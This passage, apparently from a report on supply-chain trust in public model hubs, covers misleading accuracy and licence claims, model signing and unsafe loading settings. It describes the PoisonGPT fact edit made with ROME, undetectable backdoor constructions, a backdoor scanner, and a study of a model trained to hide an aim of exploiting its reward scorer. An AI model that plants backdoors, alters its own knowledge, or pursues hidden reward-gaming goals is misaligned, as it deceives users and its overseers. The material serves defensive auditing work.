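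Hugging Face (2026) describes a fuller version of this plan, which the two companies announced at Microsoft's Build 2026 conference. For each model in the new collection, Microsoft reviews the licence, checks for custom code, downloads the weights once and stores them in Azure. It accepts only safetensors files, and it fixes or excludes models that need to run external Python code when they load, unless it has rigorously reviewed that code. Microsoft then tests each model with the software and processors that will run it. Customers can deploy the model without connecting to Hugging Face, so a later takeover of the model's name there would not affect them.

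The collection held thousands of models in July 2026, a small part of what Hugging Face offers. Other models in Microsoft's catalogue may still come directly from the hub. If a model's authors restrict access, Microsoft asks the customer for a Hugging Face access token and downloads the model during deployment, which suggests that it doesn't keep copies of these models.

The new process also depends on the first download being genuine. Microsoft checks the weights against the model card before storing them, but a stranger who had already taken over the name could have written the card too.

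## Performance, licence and behaviour claims that reviewers do not test

A model can come from the right account, contain no malware and still have a misleading record. The stated accuracy may be too high, the licence may offer rights that the developer doesn't have, or the model may give false answers that the description doesn't mention. A reviewer who reads only the record is unlikely to notice these problems, because the record doesn't contain the evidence of them.

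### Stated and measured accuracy

In 2022, Jiang and colleagues tested performance claims on Hugging Face by running the models they audited on test data and comparing the results with the scores stated in the models' metadata.

| Task | Models examined | Models with a claim the team could check |
|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in images | 53 | 8 |
| Classifying images | 26 | 4 |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | 160 | 136 |

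Only 12 of the 79 image models made a claim that the team could check. Some of the stated scores were wrong by more than five percentage points, even for models from large companies such as Meta. That difference is big in practice, since a 90% accurate model makes twice as many mistakes as a 95% accurate one. The team does not report how many models' scores were off by that much, so the test shows that wrong scores existed in 2022 but not how common they were.

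Jiang and colleagues were mainly worried about security. An unexpectedly low result could warn users that somebody had tampered with a model, but if stated scores are routinely wrong, users will probably blame the documentation instead.

For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023), several of the same researchers interviewed people who reuse models. Most interviewees mentioned differences between claimed and actual performance. Some users could not reproduce a model's result even with the same datasets and hardware as its author.

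*Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer and larger test. The researchers examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face that sort texts into three kinds of sentiment, and ran them on tweets, Amazon reviews and financial news. They report that about 88% of the model authors overstated their models' performance.

The 88% figure is better evidence that a score on a model card may not carry over to other texts than that authors are dishonest. About 80% of the models lacked detailed information about training and evaluation, so the researchers often could not have repeated the author's own test. An author may honestly report 90% on hotel reviews for a model that scores 70% on tweets. One of the paper's examples, a German sentiment model, ranked 12th in downloads but 266th in its score on the easier tweets. Those tweets are in English, so the result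 is weak evidence of how well the model handles German.

A correct score can also mislead. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (Asadpour, 2026) compares a set of Central Kurdish computer voices with the paper that describes them. The developers trained one voice on audiobooks read by a woman, one on audiobooks read by a man, and one on a man's studio recordings. In a listening test with 88 people and 3,101 ratings, the woman's voice scored 4.08 out of 5 and the studio voice 4.06. The paper describing the voices calls the difference marginal, but the model card says the woman's voice "achieved the highest overall subjective score" and recommends it for general use.

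The card's statement is true, but the difference is too small to mean much. Even if listeners had rated only the computer voices, each voice would have received only about 1,000 ratings, and chance alone could move its average by about 0.06. The listeners also rated the original human recordings, and the woman again came first. Each computer voice scored 0.33 or 0.34 below the person it imitated, so the ranking may reflect the human speakers more than the models, which users cannot learn from the card.

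Some scores are impossible to check because the developers don't publish the test. The *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection* describes a model that detects prompt injections, texts written to make a language model ignore its instructions. The card reports an accuracy of 0.9999, or one mistake in 10,000, on "the evaluation set". The developers built their data from several public datasets, but the card doesn't say which examples they kept for testing. The card's metadata field for results, which other software could read, is empty.

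### What a verified score confirms

A hub could run the tests itself. Hugging Face now puts a "verified" badge on a score if the evaluation ran on the company's own computing service with a standard testing tool. The badge is much stronger evidence than a number typed into a model card, because the author can't simply make up the result. It doesn't rule out that the model saw the test questions during training, and it covers only the tests that somebody chose to run.

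"Verified" can mean much less elsewhere. Evaluation Cards, a site that collects test results, gives a "verified" checkmark to scores that arrive through the developer's own Hugging Face organisation. Its guide, *Get a verified checkmark*, describes the checkmark as a sign that the numbers come straight from the source. The checkmark protects a developer from false scores that strangers submit, but the developer also has the most to gain from a high score.

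### A licence that is valid in form and wrong in law

A format check will accept `apache-2.0` in the licence field even if a base model or dataset has stricter terms, but developers cannot grant rights they don't have.

The prompt injection model shows how licence terms can get lost. Its developer, Laiyer AI, fine-tuned a Microsoft model on a mixture of datasets. According to Laiyer AI's *Announcing LLM Guard 0.3.3 Release*, it then added the result to LLM Guard, a program that screens messages to and from a language model.

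| Part of the chain | Name | Declared licence | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | No Robots | CC BY-NC 4.0 | Forbidden |
| Base model | DeBERTa-v3-base | MIT | Allowed |
| Fine-tuned model | deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection | Apache 2.0 | Allowed |
| Application | LLM Guard | MIT | Allowed |

Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists an MIT licence for this version of LLM Guard, and the model inside it is licensed under Apache 2.0. The model card lists twelve datasets, however, and one of them, *No Robots* (Rajani, Tunstall and colleagues, 2023), allows only non-commercial use. A bank that wanted to use the program in its customer chatbot would have learned of this restriction only by opening the page for each dataset.

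The bank could not easily have bought permission either, because the vendor that supplied the dataset's texts had asked to remain anonymous. In *non-commercial license*, a discussion on the dataset's Hugging Face page, the dataset's makers explain that the vendor required the restriction.

The restriction may not apply to the model at all. When a user asked about this in the same discussion, someone who said they were not a lawyer replied that the prevailing view treated a model's licence as independent of its training data. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), which describes a collection of Dutch texts for training language models, calls the question unresolved. One argument for applying the restriction is that training transforms the data into the model's weights, which would make the model a derivative work. The corpus leaves out non-commercial data to avoid the risk.

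Some developers do pass such terms on. *The Commercial Tax* (2026) reports that an NVIDIA representative said the company could not offer its NV-Embed model for commercial use because it had trained the model on non-commercial datasets. Laiyer AI may have been entitled to choose Apache 2.0, but NVIDIA, in a similar position, did not allow commercial use. The bank's lawyer would want to know that the training data's terms might limit commercial use of the model, and the licence field does not show this.

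Terms from a base model are harder to dismiss, because a fine-tuned model is an altered copy of the original weights. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2024) released the code of their speech model, *F5-TTS*, under the MIT licence but restricted the weights to non-commercial use because of the training data. The page for a Spanish adaptation, *E2 F5 TTS SPANISH*, gives a licence that allows commercial use if people share their changes under the same terms. Its author chose that licence because some of the Spanish recordings required it. The author had evidently read the datasets' terms, but the new licence omits the restriction on the base model's weights.

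The Kurdish voices come from the same base model but have a stricter licence, which forbids commercial use and the sharing of modified versions. Asadpour says the ban on commercial use comes from the base model, and that the audiobooks' writers and narrators required the ban on sharing modified versions as a condition of using their recordings. Neither reason is on the model card, so a reader who wanted to publish a corrected version would probably ask the researchers for permission, which they couldn't give.

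A hub could catch some of these conflicts with a script that looks up the licence of every dataset and base model listed in a model's record, and flags any licence stricter than the new model's. This check would have flagged the prompt injection model. However, it would also give developers a reason to leave datasets out of their records, because a model with no listed datasets would pass.

### How often licences change between Hugging Face and GitHub

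Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, measured how licences change from datasets to models and from models to applications. They collected the metadata of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models, then searched GitHub for programs that used any of 9,112 popular models. They analysed the structure of each Python file to find commands that load or run a model, which excluded programs that only mentioned one in a comment. This left 136,375 repositories.

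The researchers then compared the licences at each step. Their rules covered ordinary software licences, Creative Commons licences and licences specific to some AI developers, which may, for instance, forbid certain military uses. They also applied two older sets of rules to the same data, one from the European Union and one from an earlier research project called PeaTMOSS.

| Step | Conflicts under the new rules | Under the EU's rules | Under PeaTMOSS's rules |
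|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 17.5% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| Model to application | 35.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% |

The results for applications vary so much mainly because the older rules were not designed for AI licences. Under the new rules, 84.9% of the conflicts at this step were between a model's AI licence and an application's permissive licence, such as MIT. Jewitt and colleagues attribute the lower figures to a failure to recognise AI licences.

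They have a point, but the 35.5% is a rate of mismatched labels, not proven violations. Many applications contain only a model's name and download the weights from Hugging Face when they run, so their developers may have meant the MIT licence to cover only their own code. The researchers note that an application's code can have a different licence if the model's original terms are included. They also found that developers could resolve 86.4% of these conflicts by choosing another licence for the application. Most of the others would remain because no licence on the application can remove a restriction on the model.

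Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, found an even higher rate, with at least one conflict in 52% of 68,778 chains. They define a conflict very broadly. Their count includes missing licences and MIT-licensed programs that use an Apache 2.0 model, a combination few developers would worry about.

Wang and colleagues reported 60 apparent licence conflicts to the developers responsible. Eleven developers agreed, nine disagreed and 40 had not replied. One confirmed case involves a model with the same name as Laiyer AI's, which has an Apache 2.0 licence but uses a non-commercial dataset. The paper hides the owner's name but records the problem as fixed. The nine disagreements suggest that a conflict found by automated comparison is a reason to ask the developer, not proof that the conflict is real.

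A model may have a correct licence label but lack material its licence requires. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 require anyone who passes on a copy to include the licence text and any copyright notice. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, looked for both in 4,077 models with permissive labels. The full licence text was missing from 95.8% of the models, and 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Of the GitHub applications they examined, 74.2% had both.

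The researchers argue that using such a model may fall outside its licence, which would leave the user without permission. A court might well accept a clear label as permission, especially from the model's own author. But a company that wants to comply can't copy a notice that the author never wrote. A hub could solve much of this by adding the standard text automatically when an uploader selects a licence and enters the copyright holder's name.

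### PoisonGPT and the first man on the moon

*PoisonGPT* describes how Huynh and Hardouin, two employees of the French company Mithril Security, altered a language model in 2023 so that it gave one false answer. They edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from EleutherAI, to name Yuri Gagarin instead of Neil Armstrong as the first man to land on the moon.

They used a published method called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, which changes a model directly instead of training it on new examples. Inside a language model, each layer turns lists of numbers into other lists by multiplying them by a large table of weights. Call the table *W*, and let *k* be the list that represents "the first man who landed on the moon". The layer's output, *Wk*, helps later layers arrive at "Neil Armstrong". ROME replaces the table with

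*W′* = *W* + *ab*ᵀ,

where *a* and *b* are two new lists of numbers. The output for any *k* then becomes *Wk* + (*b*·*k*)*a*. The method chooses *b* so that *b*·*k* is large for the chosen subject and close to zero for most others, which leaves their outputs almost unchanged. It chooses *a* so that the new output leads to "Yuri Gagarin".

Huynh and Hardouin tested the original and edited models on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, and found that accuracy differed by only 0.1%. A hub that used this score to decide which models to accept would have treated them alike. However, a toxic language benchmark wouldn't be expected to test whether a model knows who landed on the moon. The result supports the claim that an unrelated test can miss an edit, but one benchmark can't establish that the edit changed nothing else.

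They uploaded the model to an account called EleuterAI, without the "h" in the real name. According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), the page warned that the account was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research, but it didn't mention the false answer. People downloaded the model more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it. Huynh thought most of these people already knew about the experiment, and there is no sign that anyone used the model in a product.

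A reviewer could have rejected the page because of the account name, as with the fake Privacy Filter. The same model, under an honest name and described as an adaptation of GPT-J-6B, would have had an ordinary record. Every detail in that description could have been accurate even if it didn't mention the change to the model's answer about the moon landing.

A malware scan would not have detected the edit, which changes the model's weights and adds no code. A run on one sample input would also have missed it, unless the input was about the moon. The altered file's digest would have differed from the original's, but so does the digest of every honestly fine-tuned model, so comparing digests is useful only when an uploader claims to offer an exact copy.

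The model gave everyone the wrong answer, so anyone who asked the right question could have discovered the falsehood. An attacker who wants to stay hidden can instead plant a backdoor with a secret trigger.

### What the theorem on undetectable backdoors says

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are practically impossible to find. Their two main results rest on different assumptions and apply to different kinds of inspection.

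One result concerns a tester who can give the model inputs and see its answers but can't look inside. Suppose a dishonest developer starts with a sound classifier, *h*, and makes a version with a backdoor, *h′*. The developer keeps a secret key that lets them change any input slightly so that *h′* gives the answer they want. Without the key, no efficient tester has more than a negligible chance of finding an input on which *h* and *h′* disagree.

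The proof relies on digital signatures, which computers also use to confirm that a software update comes from its maker. The developer adds a part to the classifier that checks for a valid signature hidden in small details of the input, such as tiny changes in pixel brightness, and changes the answer if it finds one. A tester would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor, so the result assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which almost all cryptographers believe.

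Someone who could read the model's weights might notice the part that checks signatures. The other result covers this case, but only for certain simple models. In one, called random Fourier features, the developer draws many random wave patterns and trains the model only to combine them. A dishonest developer creates the backdoor by drawing the patterns from a slightly different distribution, then does the training honestly. Even a tester with the complete model and all its training data cannot efficiently tell it from an honestly made one, provided that a mathematical problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is as hard as cryptographers think. The researchers prove a similar result for networks with a single layer of random units, under a different assumption.

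A hub therefore can't promise that a model has no backdoor just because it passed many tests. But the theorem shows only that a skilled attacker can build an undetectable backdoor, so other backdoors may still be detectable. The result about reading the weights also doesn't extend to the large language models on Hugging Face, because their developers train all the layers.

### Backdoors and hidden aims that researchers can find

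Attackers usually plant a backdoor in a language model by training it on examples that contain the trigger. Models tend to memorise these examples, and *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that uses this to look for backdoors. The scanner first gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data. It then tries pieces of this text as possible triggers and looks for unusual patterns in the model's internal attention and in how certain the model is of its output.

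The scanner works without advance knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. It recovered working triggers from several kinds of backdoored models, with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It works best when the backdoor always produces the same response, and is less reliable when the response varies, for example when the backdoor inserts a different security flaw into each program the model writes. It needs the model's weights, which an open hub has. It would probably have missed PoisonGPT, which has no trigger and no poisoned training examples to repeat.

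Human investigators can find subtler problems if they have enough access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to exploit errors in the automated system that scores answers during training. They asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, did not.

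Unlike a hub's staff, the teams knew there was something to find. A large hub also receives too many models to investigate each one this way. Still, the experiment suggests that access to training data can make a real difference to an investigation, and most records on Hugging Face don't even name the data.

### Evidence about training data

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) reports that datasets were named for only 39% of about 98,000 models, while a licence was declared for 73%. Kadasi and colleagues examined 500 sentiment models and found training datasets disclosed for about 15%. The samples differ too much to show a trend.

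A dataset's name is also not always enough to find it. In their 2026 audit, Jewitt and colleagues collected 12,514 different dataset names from model records and could match only 10,193 to a dataset on Hugging Face. The others may have been private, deleted or misspelt.

A hub could demand more than a name, and each kind of evidence would let readers verify something different.

| Evidence a hub could demand | What a reader could verify | What would remain unproven |
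|---|---|---|
| The name of each dataset | The dataset exists, and its licence permits the use | The developer used it, and used nothing else |
| A digest or commit identifier for each dataset | Which version the developer means | The developer trained on that version |
| The training code and settings | They are complete and agree with the description | They produced these weights |
| A record of the training signed by secure hardware | The stated code and data produced these weights | The data is harmless, accurate and lawful to use |

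The first two would take an honest developer a few minutes. They would have made the licence conflict in the prompt injection model easy to find, and would let other people look for test questions in the training data. A dishonest developer could still leave out a dataset, and readers would have no way to tell.

An honest developer can still publish the wrong training settings. The Kurdish voices came with a settings file that listed eight graphics processors and eleven passes through the data. According to the paper, the researchers used one processor, and Asadpour calculates that eleven passes could not have produced the roughly 275,000 training steps in the paper's charts. The researchers had apparently copied the file from the base model's developers and changed only what they needed. A reviewer who only checked that the file was present would have approved it. The release also mixed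 the test recordings with the training recordings without labels, so anyone who trained a new model on all of them would have no unseen recordings left to test it fairly.

Users can rarely verify a model by repeating its training and comparing the weights. Huynh and Hardouin explain that small random differences in hardware and software lead to different weights even with the same code and data, and that retraining a large model costs too much for most people. A repeated run can show that the stated recipe gives a similar model, but it can't rule out that someone later changed a single fact in the original.

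Secure hardware could close this gap. A special processor would run the training and sign a statement containing the digests of the code, the data and the finished weights. If someone then edited the weights with ROME, the digest of the edited weights would no longer match the signed one. Mithril Security was developing such a product, AICert, and PoisonGPT was partly an advertisement for it, as Hugging Face said in its reply to Vice. Hugging Face agreed, however, that developers should document their training data openly and connect it verifiably to the model. The method requires developers to train on suitable machines from the start, so it can't provide evidence for the millions of models already on the hub.

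Many developers also have reasons not to disclose their data, such as privacy, contracts or competition. When a user asked which datasets Laiyer AI's successor model was trained on and under what licences, the maintainer replied that the company had to balance transparency with confidentiality. In Protect AI's *Details of training dataset(s)*, the maintainer also says that the company complies with all necessary licences and credits datasets where required. This may well be true. A hub could check the licences by reviewing the full list in confidence and publishing only the result, but readers would then have to trust the hub's staff instead of the developer.

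## What downstream users can check for themselves

Downstream users can guard against several of these dangers without waiting for a hub to act. The table lists the main measures.

| Measure | Risk it removes | Risk it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pin a commit or digest | Later changes to the files, or a new owner of the name | Anything already wrong with that version |
| Choose safetensors | Code hidden in a pickle weights file | Code elsewhere in the repository |
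| Refuse remote code | Python files that run when the model loads | Scripts the user runs by hand, and flaws in the loading library |
| Read the code | Obvious malicious or careless code | Well-disguised code, and anything in the weights |
| Run the model without credentials or a network | Theft of passwords and files | Wrong or manipulated answers |
| Keep an internal copy | Deletion or replacement of the original | Harm already in the copy |
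| Verify the publisher's signature | Changes made after the publisher signed | A dishonest publisher or a stolen key |

Hugging Face advises users to review a repository's code as well as pin a commit, as Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) report in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*. Pinning a commit fixes which files the user downloads, but does not protect them from later changes. Siddiq and colleagues warn that an attacker who can alter a computer's cache of downloaded models can plant code that runs the next time someone loads one. On a shared server, it is therefore safer to recheck the files' digests before each use.

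Choosing safetensors and refusing remote code work best together, because each blocks a way for malicious code to run that the other leaves open. With `use_safetensors=True`, Transformers, Hugging Face's main loading library, stops with an error instead of falling back on pickle. Most users can refuse remote code with little inconvenience, because few models on Hugging Face need it.

There are often few files of custom code to read. In the collection that Siddiq and colleagues studied, a repository with custom code had on average about one and a half Python files that could run during loading. A reader should look for network connections, operating system commands, text that the program runs as code, and access to files outside the model's folder. But these files usually import other libraries, which few people will read.

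Isolating a model limits the damage if a user misses malicious code when reading its files. Users can download the files first, then run the model in a container or virtual machine with no internet connection, no passwords and only the folders it needs. Malicious code can then access little data and can't send it out, unless it exploits a flaw in the isolation software. The restrictions have to stay in place after testing because the code may be written to activate later.

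People who use an internal copy of a model won't see later warnings on the hub, so somebody has to record which page the copy came from and revisit that page.

### How model signing works

A signature lets a user confirm who published a set of files and that nobody has changed them since, which a digest alone can't do if an attacker controls the page it appears on.

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The publisher's software computes a digest of every file in the model, lists the digests in a manifest, and signs the manifest with a private key, a number that only the publisher should have. The signature goes into a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model.

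The user downloads the model, the signature file and the publisher's certificate, which contains the public key that matches the private key. A free program recomputes the digests, compares them with the manifest and uses the public key to check the signature. The check fails if anyone has altered even one weight or signed with a different key.

Publishers who don't want to look after a private key can use Sigstore, an open-source signing service. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows how a user checks a signature by entering the publisher identity they expect, such as an email address, and the login service that confirms it.

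A user who checks a model's signature has to know which signer to expect. The Open-OSS account could have signed its fake Privacy Filter with its own key, and the signature would have been valid. A signature also doesn't show who made the model. One signed entry in NVIDIA's catalogue is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, and NVIDIA's signature confirms only that the copy came from NVIDIA.

Users can also check which files the signature covers. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), publishers commonly sign only some files, such as the weights, so an attacker can still change the templates. Signing the whole release would prevent this, but publishers on open hubs rarely do it.

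### How many publishers sign their models

Developers from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer led work on version 1.0 of the signing tool (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle has integrated the standard. OpenAI's genuine Privacy Filter on Hugging Face came with a signature file.

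There appears to be no count of signed models for 2026. The best evidence about Hugging Face is older and concerns signed commits. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu et al., 2024) examined about 2.02 million commits from 2023 and found signatures on about 1,240. Hugging Face marked 296 of these as valid. It does not publish its users' public keys, so the researchers couldn't find out why the others failed.

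A hub could increase the number of signed models by requiring signatures. Maven Central, a site for Java software, requires them, and 97.1% of its files from 2023 were signed. Schorlemmer and colleagues found that a site's rules affected signing, while news of major attacks had no measurable effect. However, about a quarter of Maven Central's signatures were invalid, mostly because of expired, missing or faulty keys.

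Models are also harder to sign than most software. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that the largest models exceed a terabyte, which makes their digests slow to compute, and that every fine-tuned or compressed version needs a new signature.

Someone other than the original developer usually makes the compressed versions of a model. The developer's signature doesn't match the compressed file, and a signature from the person who compressed it doesn't show that they started from the genuine model. One way to check is to repeat the compression and see whether it produces exactly the same file.

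In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories and found that none recorded everything needed to reproduce their files. They tried to reproduce files from four of the repositories. Using only the published information, they could not reproduce any file in a popular 4-bit format. After they worked out two missing details about the software settings and the compression recipe, seven of the eight files they tested matched exactly. The missing information therefore shows poor record-keeping, not tampering, and publishers could fix much of it by recording a few more settings.

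### Settings that sound safer than they are

Turning on a setting advertised as safe may not spare a user this work. Digregorio and colleagues examined how five popular libraries save and load models: TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost. They looked most closely at two tools advertised as loading a complete model securely, Keras's "safe mode" and Skops, which works with scikit-learn. They found six code-execution flaws, all in these two tools.

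Three of the flaws were in Keras. In the first, the library accepted ordinary Python functions where it should have accepted only parts of a model. After the developers restricted it to trusted modules, the researchers found a second flaw that let a file use Keras's own functions to turn off safe mode. In the third, Keras silently ignored the safe mode setting for an older file format.

Skops requires users to approve any unfamiliar kinds of object in a file before it loads them. In two of its flaws, the name Skops checked could differ from the function it used, so even a careful user could approve the wrong function. The third flaw was in a feature for writing model cards, which switched to a pickle-based loader if the file wasn't in the expected format.

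The developers have fixed all six, but users get the fixes only if they update. Google's security team told the researchers that it no longer regarded safe mode as a reliable security boundary. The researchers did not examine safetensors.

The hub's scanners mislabelled some files. With Hugging Face's permission, the researchers uploaded their demonstration files several weeks after the flaws became public. The hub labelled the files for the first two Skops flaws "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the format. It labelled a harmless Keras model with a Lambda layer "Unsafe".

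### A survey of 53 users

Digregorio and colleagues also showed short loading programs to 53 people who had loaded or shared models. The participants rated how comfortable they would be running each one and gave reasons for any discomfort. The researchers did not tell them that the survey was about security.

| Setting in the program | Average comfort, out of 10 | Worried about malicious code, of 53 |
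|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 |
| PyTorch, weights-only loading off | 5.9 | 28 |
| PyTorch, weights-only loading on | 7.0 | 13 |

Some of the extra comfort is reasonable, since both settings block some attacks. But only 8 people still worried about malicious code with safe mode on, and half of them were security specialists. More than 90% of the participants who were not security specialists did not see it as a concern.

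The names of the settings may have affected how worried people were as much as the protection itself did. Turning off either `safe_mode` or `weights_only` lets a file run any code, but `safe_mode=False` worried 44 people and `weights_only=False` only 28. Of the 53 people, 39 also said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a site that scans its models.

The researchers recruited participants through social media and direct contact, and they describe the results as indicative. People may also act differently at work than their questionnaire answers suggest. Still, most participants worked in machine learning, so other users are unlikely to be better informed.

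### What developers think the trust flag does

Some developers also misunderstand `trust_remote_code=True`, despite its fairly clear name. Siddiq and colleagues read just over 600 discussions about this setting and its PyTorch equivalent, most on GitHub and the rest on Hugging Face's forums and Stack Overflow.

The flag lets the repository's Python files run, but many developers believed that it only gave permission to load metadata. Someone who believes this has no reason to read the files or isolate the program, and would probably see the flag as a formality.

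Others confused the flag with pinning. They thought that choosing a version also turned on trust, or that setting the flag also fixed the version. The flag doesn't fix a version, so a developer who sets only the flag may run different code later.

Other developers understood the danger and tried to avoid it. Some copied the repository and edited the files, which gave them control over the code but meant they had to maintain it. Others asked for the model's code to be added to the official library so that nobody would need the flag.

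These discussions show that the misunderstandings exist, but not what share of developers have them, because people who post about a setting have often run into trouble with it. Two of the researchers agreed only moderately on which posts were relevant, with a score of 0.50 where 1 is perfect agreement, and a senior colleague settled the differences.

### Flagged models in other people's software

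One developer's careless choice of model can affect many others. Nguyen and colleagues took 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's public database listed as unsafe in January 2026, and searched for them in code on GitHub and elsewhere on Hugging Face.

| Where the flagged models appeared | Flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 5,040 repositories |
| GitHub repositories that publish software packages | 68 | 185 packages |
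| As the base for fine-tuned models | 136 | 419 new models |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 | 1,239 Spaces |

Someone who visits a Space or installs one of the 185 packages, most of them container images, may never learn that a flagged model is involved. One model that judges the tone of a text appeared in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 Spaces. It was also the base for 24 other models, only four of which had moved to safetensors.

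The researchers also analysed 1,156 Python files, excluding tests, for common patterns in how programs use these models. None of the patterns included a digest comparison or any other check of where the model came from. Some programs had an "if" statement before the loading command, but it only controlled things like whether to download the model again.

The researchers then identified 553 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way they considered vulnerable to the flagged problem. This number is probably too high because it includes 16 uses of Keras that did not explicitly set safe mode, which is on by default. It also includes PyTorch programs that left out `weights_only`, but leaving it out is dangerous only in versions from before restricted loading became the default.

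The larger figures need similar care, because scanners also flag harmless models. The flagged model that appeared most often on GitHub was one Hugging Face made for testing software. And a model's name in a file doesn't prove that anyone ran the program.

However, the search missed programs that assemble a model's name while running, and it missed all private code. Private code might be less exposed, since a company may check a model before it reaches the program. Nguyen and colleagues describe their figures as an approximation of exposure and report no confirmed attacks.

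### How a small team could check a model

Suppose three people at a town archive want to transcribe old handwritten letters, and one of them can program in Python. They find a suitable model, `anna/old-letters`, on Hugging Face. Its weights are in safetensors format, but loading the model requires two Python files.

They first check whether the account is Anna's. Her research paper links to the same repository, so it probably is. They then look for a way to avoid remote code, but find neither a newer version of Transformers that includes the model's design nor another model that does the job nearly as well.

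The programmer notes the full commit identifier and downloads that version without loading it. The folder contains no pickle files or installation scripts. Anna has not signed the files, so there is no signature to verify. A colleague reads the licence and checks the linked base model and datasets for stricter terms.

Next, the programmer reads the two Python files and the configuration. One file downloads a list of old spellings from another repository without naming a version. The programmer downloads the list separately, looks through it, and changes the code to use the local copy. If the code had contained a long block of unreadable text or a command to the operating system, the team would have stopped here.

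They now run the model in a container with no internet connection or passwords. They test it on 50 letters that the archive has already transcribed. This test is more useful to them than Anna's stated accuracy because it uses the kind of handwriting they need to read. The model makes few enough mistakes to be useful.

Finally, they store the files and their digests on the archive's own server. Everyone loads the model from there, still without internet access. When Anna publishes a new version, the programmer compares the changed files before anyone uses it.

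The team still takes a lot on trust. Testing the model on fifty letters would be unlikely to reveal a backdoor, and nobody can confirm Anna's account of her training data or her right to license the model. The files could have been altered before the download. The team also depends on the programmer's judgement and on the developers of PyTorch, Transformers and the container software. A hospital would need much stronger evidence, but for an archive the worst remaining danger is probably a false transcription, which staff can catch by comparing samples with the originals.

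### Who lacks the skill or time

Without the programmer, the archive could still have checked the account and the licence and tested the model on its own letters, but it could not have judged the code. Many people who use models through an application are in the same position, including many of the biologists who use the BioImage Model Zoo.

Even developers rarely inspect the models they use. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 95 people whose programs on GitHub used Hugging Face models. Only 14.7% said they verified a base model by auditing it by hand or inspecting its weights, while 40% relied on details such as the model card and tags. Asked for their three main concerns, 42.1% chose performance that doesn't match the claims, and 18.9% chose security flaws. Only about 5% of the people invited took part, and they may well have been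 more interested in the subject than most.

An AI coding assistant could do some of these checks, but users shouldn't assume that it will. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) describes tests in which assistants installed research software. None of them ran a command to verify a package before installing it, including those using the most expensive hosted model, which cost 70 times as much as the cheapest. The tests only covered software packages, so assistants might treat models differently. The paper recommends building a compulsory verification step into the program that runs the assistant.

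One programmer on a team can write a loading function that accepts only approved commits and safetensors files and refuses remote code unless somebody has reviewed it. Colleagues who don't know what a commit is then get the same protection. Nguyen and colleagues found that many libraries download models through the same few Hugging Face functions, so Hugging Face could protect far more people by adding warnings or approval steps to those functions.
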